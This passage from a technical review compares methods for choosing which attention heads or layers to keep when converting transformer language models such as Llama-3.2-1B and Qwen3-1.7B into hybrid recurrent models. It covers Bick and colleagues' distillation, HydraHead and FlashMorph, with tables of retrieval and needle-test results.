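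Some of the reshuffling may come from an unreliable initial ranking. Accuracy was 16.8% after removing the teacher's 20th-ranked head and 18.1% after removing the 40th, a difference so small that chance could easily decide which heads are in the top 20. The ranking probably used a harder version of the task than the main evaluation, where the intact teacher scored 99.3%. Otherwise, each of the 40 heads would be indispensable, and a student with 10 of them couldn't do the task.

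#### How much performance comes back?

Bick and colleagues report coverage, the student's average score as a percentage of the teacher's. The retrieval average includes five tests: the dictionary task, MMLU, GSM8K, SWDE, and Lambada, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Attention heads kept | Dictionary | SWDE | MMLU | GSM8K | Retrieval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 39.2 | 25.1 | 49.2% |
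| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 88.3% |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 95.8% |
| 512 (all) | 99.4 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 35.8 | 98.2% |
| Teacher | 99.3 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 33.1 | 100% |

Ten heads, or 2% of the total, are enough for 95% coverage. On the general-knowledge tests, the student matched the teacher even without attention.

The average makes the recovery look more complete than it is, because it includes the dictionary task, which Bick and colleagues used to choose the heads. Without that task, coverage rises from 66% with no attention heads to 93% with ten. On MMLU, ten heads close only about 43% of the gap between the student without attention and the teacher, and the figure is the same for a second teacher, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The partial recovery on MMLU fits the results from Zamba2, where the heads that mattered most for a dictionary task were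 mostly different from those that mattered for MMLU.

Bick and colleagues also repeated the Llama student's final training stage with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a teacher, which may be why some students did better than Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K.

#### The memory saving

Bick and colleagues calculate that the student needs 11.0 MB of memory for 4,096 tokens. A hybrid that keeps attention in a quarter of its layers needs 35.8 MB, one that keeps it in half needs 69.2 MB, and the teacher needs 134.2 MB. They report a five- to sixfold saving over other hybrids, but the saving over the quarter-attention hybrid is 3.3-fold at this length.

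The calculation assumes ten attention heads and a recurrent state an eighth of the usual size, but the 95% coverage comes from a model with the full-size state. The student tested with the smaller state had 20 attention heads and 90.0% coverage. By the same formula, ten heads with the full-size state would need about 14.5 MB at 4,096 tokens. The quarter-attention hybrid would need 2.5 times as much at that length, but no more than the ten-head model at 128 tokens.

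Attention does most of the retrieval in this student, but the recurrent heads also contribute. With the same 20 attention heads, shrinking the recurrent state to an eighth of its usual size lowered dictionary accuracy from 99.3% to 90.0%, and shrinking it to a sixteenth lowered accuracy to 72.6%.

### Are whole layers too coarse?

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also mixes both kinds of head within a layer. It starts from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads, and replaces most heads with Gated DeltaNet.

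To rank the heads, they ran the model on needle tests and on copies of those tests with a different number as the answer. They transplanted each head's output from the altered run into the original one and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the number from the altered run. They also traced which earlier heads influenced the answer through these heads. A head counted as critical if it accounted for at least 1% of the difference between the two runs. By this measure, 29 heads (6.5%) were critical and 407 of the others were dispensable.

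When Tan and colleagues disabled the top-ranked 1% of heads, about four or five, needle accuracy fell from nearly perfect to a small fraction. Disabling the same number of random heads did almost no harm. These tests used the original Qwen3-1.7B, so they locate the teacher's retrieval heads but don't show whether those heads keep their roles in the student. The disabling method may also exaggerate the damage, because it replaces each disabled head's output with its output from the altered run, which could actively steer the model to the wrong number.

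Tan and colleagues conclude that retrieval depends on individual heads rather than whole layers, so a hybrid that keeps or replaces attention one whole layer at a time must either keep unimportant heads or lose critical ones. Bick and colleagues, by contrast, describe the important heads of Llama-3.2-1B as clustered in layers 8 to 10.

The two models differ less than these descriptions suggest, because in both the critical heads are more common in some layers than others, and those layers also contain many unimportant heads. Llama's top 20 heads are spread over 11 of its 16 layers, with only seven of them in layers 8 to 10. Layer 5 alone has eight of the top 40. In Qwen3-1.7B, Tan and colleagues count ten layers that contain both a critical head and several replaceable ones. Since 91% of all heads are replaceable, very few layers could contain a critical head without several replaceable ones.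 The 29 critical heads therefore seem to be in only ten to twelve of the 28 layers, and Tan and colleagues note that such heads are concentrated in deeper layers.

#### Choosing heads within or across layers

Tan and colleagues trained student models using five methods for choosing which quarter of the heads to keep. The table gives the students' average accuracy on RULER's needle tests.

| Choice of attention heads | One needle, 16,000–32,000 tokens | One needle, 64,000–256,000 tokens | Several needles, 64,000–256,000 tokens |
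|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 13.7 |
| Random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 17.4 |
| Random across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 5.3 |
| Highest-ranked within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 16.0 |
| Highest-ranked across the model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 25.9 |

At the longer lengths, choosing the best heads within each layer was no better than choosing at random. The large gain came from letting some layers have more attention heads than others. The experiment therefore supports measuring individual heads, but it also shows that their distribution across layers matters a great deal.

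Tan and colleagues kept only an eighth of the attention heads. Requiring at least one in every layer raised single-needle accuracy at the longer context lengths from 58.1 to 81.0, so even layers without highly ranked heads seem to benefit from some attention.

In models with grouped-query attention, keeping selected heads requires a larger cache than keeping the same fraction of whole layers, because a retained query head still uses its group's keys and values even if the rest of the group becomes recurrent. HydraHead keeps a quarter of the heads, but its cache is 35% of the original size, compared with 25% for a hybrid that keeps a quarter of the layers.

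### Choosing layers by measurement

Most practical hybrids still keep attention in whole layers, and several conversion methods try to find the best layers to keep. There are about 1.2 million ways to choose 7 of 28 layers, too many to train and compare.

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, propose a shortcut called FlashMorph. They first train a linear-attention replacement for every layer, then run both versions and mix their outputs:

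$$H_{\text{mix}} = \alpha H_{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha) H_{\text{linear}}$$

Each layer has its own *α*, which starts at 1, and training changes only these numbers. The training loss penalises large values of *α* and any change in the model's internal activations while the model recites passkeys hidden in a long text. The layers with the largest *α* keep full attention. DuoAttention uses a similar mixture to classify heads, but this method ranks all layers against one another to allocate a limited amount of full attention.

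Lan and colleagues compare this with three earlier methods. HALO replaces one layer at a time and measures how much performance drops. KL-LS starts with linear attention in every layer and restores full attention one layer at a time. PostNAS trains a large network that contains many possible arrangements of layers, then searches among them. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B with full attention in a quarter of the layers. The needle test is the third of three single-needle tests, with Lightning Attention as the replacement. The recall columns average three tests of extracting facts from a text, with Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention (GLA) as the replacements.

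| Method | GPU hours to choose layers | Needle, 128,000 tokens | Recall, Gated DeltaNet | Recall, GLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular spacing | None | 16.4 | 62.1 | 60.7 |
| PostNAS | 2,561 | 57.2 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| KL-LS | 1,072 | 9.4 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| HALO | 15.4 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 53.1 |
| FlashMorph | 2.1 | 94.4 | 70.2 | 67.7 |

Choosing layers by measurement often helps, but not always. KL-LS did worse than regular spacing on the needle test, and both KL-LS and HALO did worse on recall with GLA. In the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, regular spacing beat FlashMorph in 7 of 12 needle tests, although FlashMorph did better on recall (52.1 against 45.2). Neither came close to the original model's 76.8 on recall, so the conversion may have been too incomplete at this scale to test the layer choice fairly.

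#### Do the methods find the same layers?

With Gated DeltaNet as the replacement, all four methods keep attention in layers 6, 11 and 21 of Qwen3-1.7B. Four random choices of seven layers would have only about 0.1 layers in common on average, so these three probably do something that is hard to replace. But with GLA as the replacement, no layer is kept by all four methods. Whether a layer needs attention therefore depends partly on what would replace it.

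The FlashMorph and HydraHead results also seem to conflict for the same teacher. HydraHead puts few attention heads in layers 0 to 17, but with Gated DeltaNet, six of FlashMorph's seven attention layers are in that range. One possible reason is that FlashMorph penalises changes in the activations of every layer. An error in an early layer affects all the later ones, so early layers may get a high *α* even if they contain no retrieval heads.

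#### Fixed placements in Llama

Bick and colleagues also tested regular spacing in Llama-3.2-1B, with four full-attention layers in different positions. Their head ranking makes it possible to count how many of the teacher's top 20 heads each arrangement keeps:

| Full-attention layers | Top 20 heads kept | Retrieval coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10, 14 | 4 | 98.3% |
| 0, 5, 10, 15 | 8 | 97.8% |
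| 0, 4, 8, 12 | 7 | 96.3% |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 4 | 92.9% |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | 5 | 89.3% |

All five arrangements keep 128 heads, but their coverage differs by up to 9 points, so position matters. However, coverage doesn't closely follow the head ranking. The best arrangement keeps only four of the top 20 heads, and two of its layers have none of the top 40, while the worst arrangement includes the highest-ranked head.

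A likely explanation is that other attention heads learned to retrieve during distillation. If so, a student with whole attention layers doesn't need all the teacher's original retrieval heads, as long as it has enough spare attention heads in suitable places. Ranking the best student's heads again would show whether its retrieval heads are new. However, keeping the right ten heads gives 95% coverage with less than a tenth as many attention heads.

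### What conversion can't show about other hybrids

A converted model starts with feed-forward layers that have already learned to use the output of particular attention heads. It is then trained to reproduce the teacher's activations or predictions. Both make it easier for the heads to keep their old roles than to develop new ones, and neither applies to a hybrid trained from scratch.

Regular spacing may therefore be a handicap mainly in conversion, where it can remove heads that the rest of the network depends on. Qwen3.5 spaces its attention layers regularly, and Tan and colleagues say their best converted model approaches a Qwen3.5 model of similar size on needle tests. The Qwen3.5 model had far more training, so the comparison doesn't show that regular spacing is best, only that a hybrid can retrieve well with it.

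The selection methods also rely heavily on artificial retrieval tests with dictionaries, needles or passkeys. A function-vector or induction head ranks high in such a test only if it helps find the answer. A converted model could therefore pass the test and still have lost heads that matter for learning a task from examples.

A researcher could test whether measured placement helps beyond conversion by training two hybrids from scratch on the same data. One would have regularly spaced attention layers, and the other would have attention in the layers that FlashMorph chose for a transformer of the same size. If the two retrieve equally well, FlashMorph's choice of layers reflects the teacher's training history more than any general need for attention at those depths.
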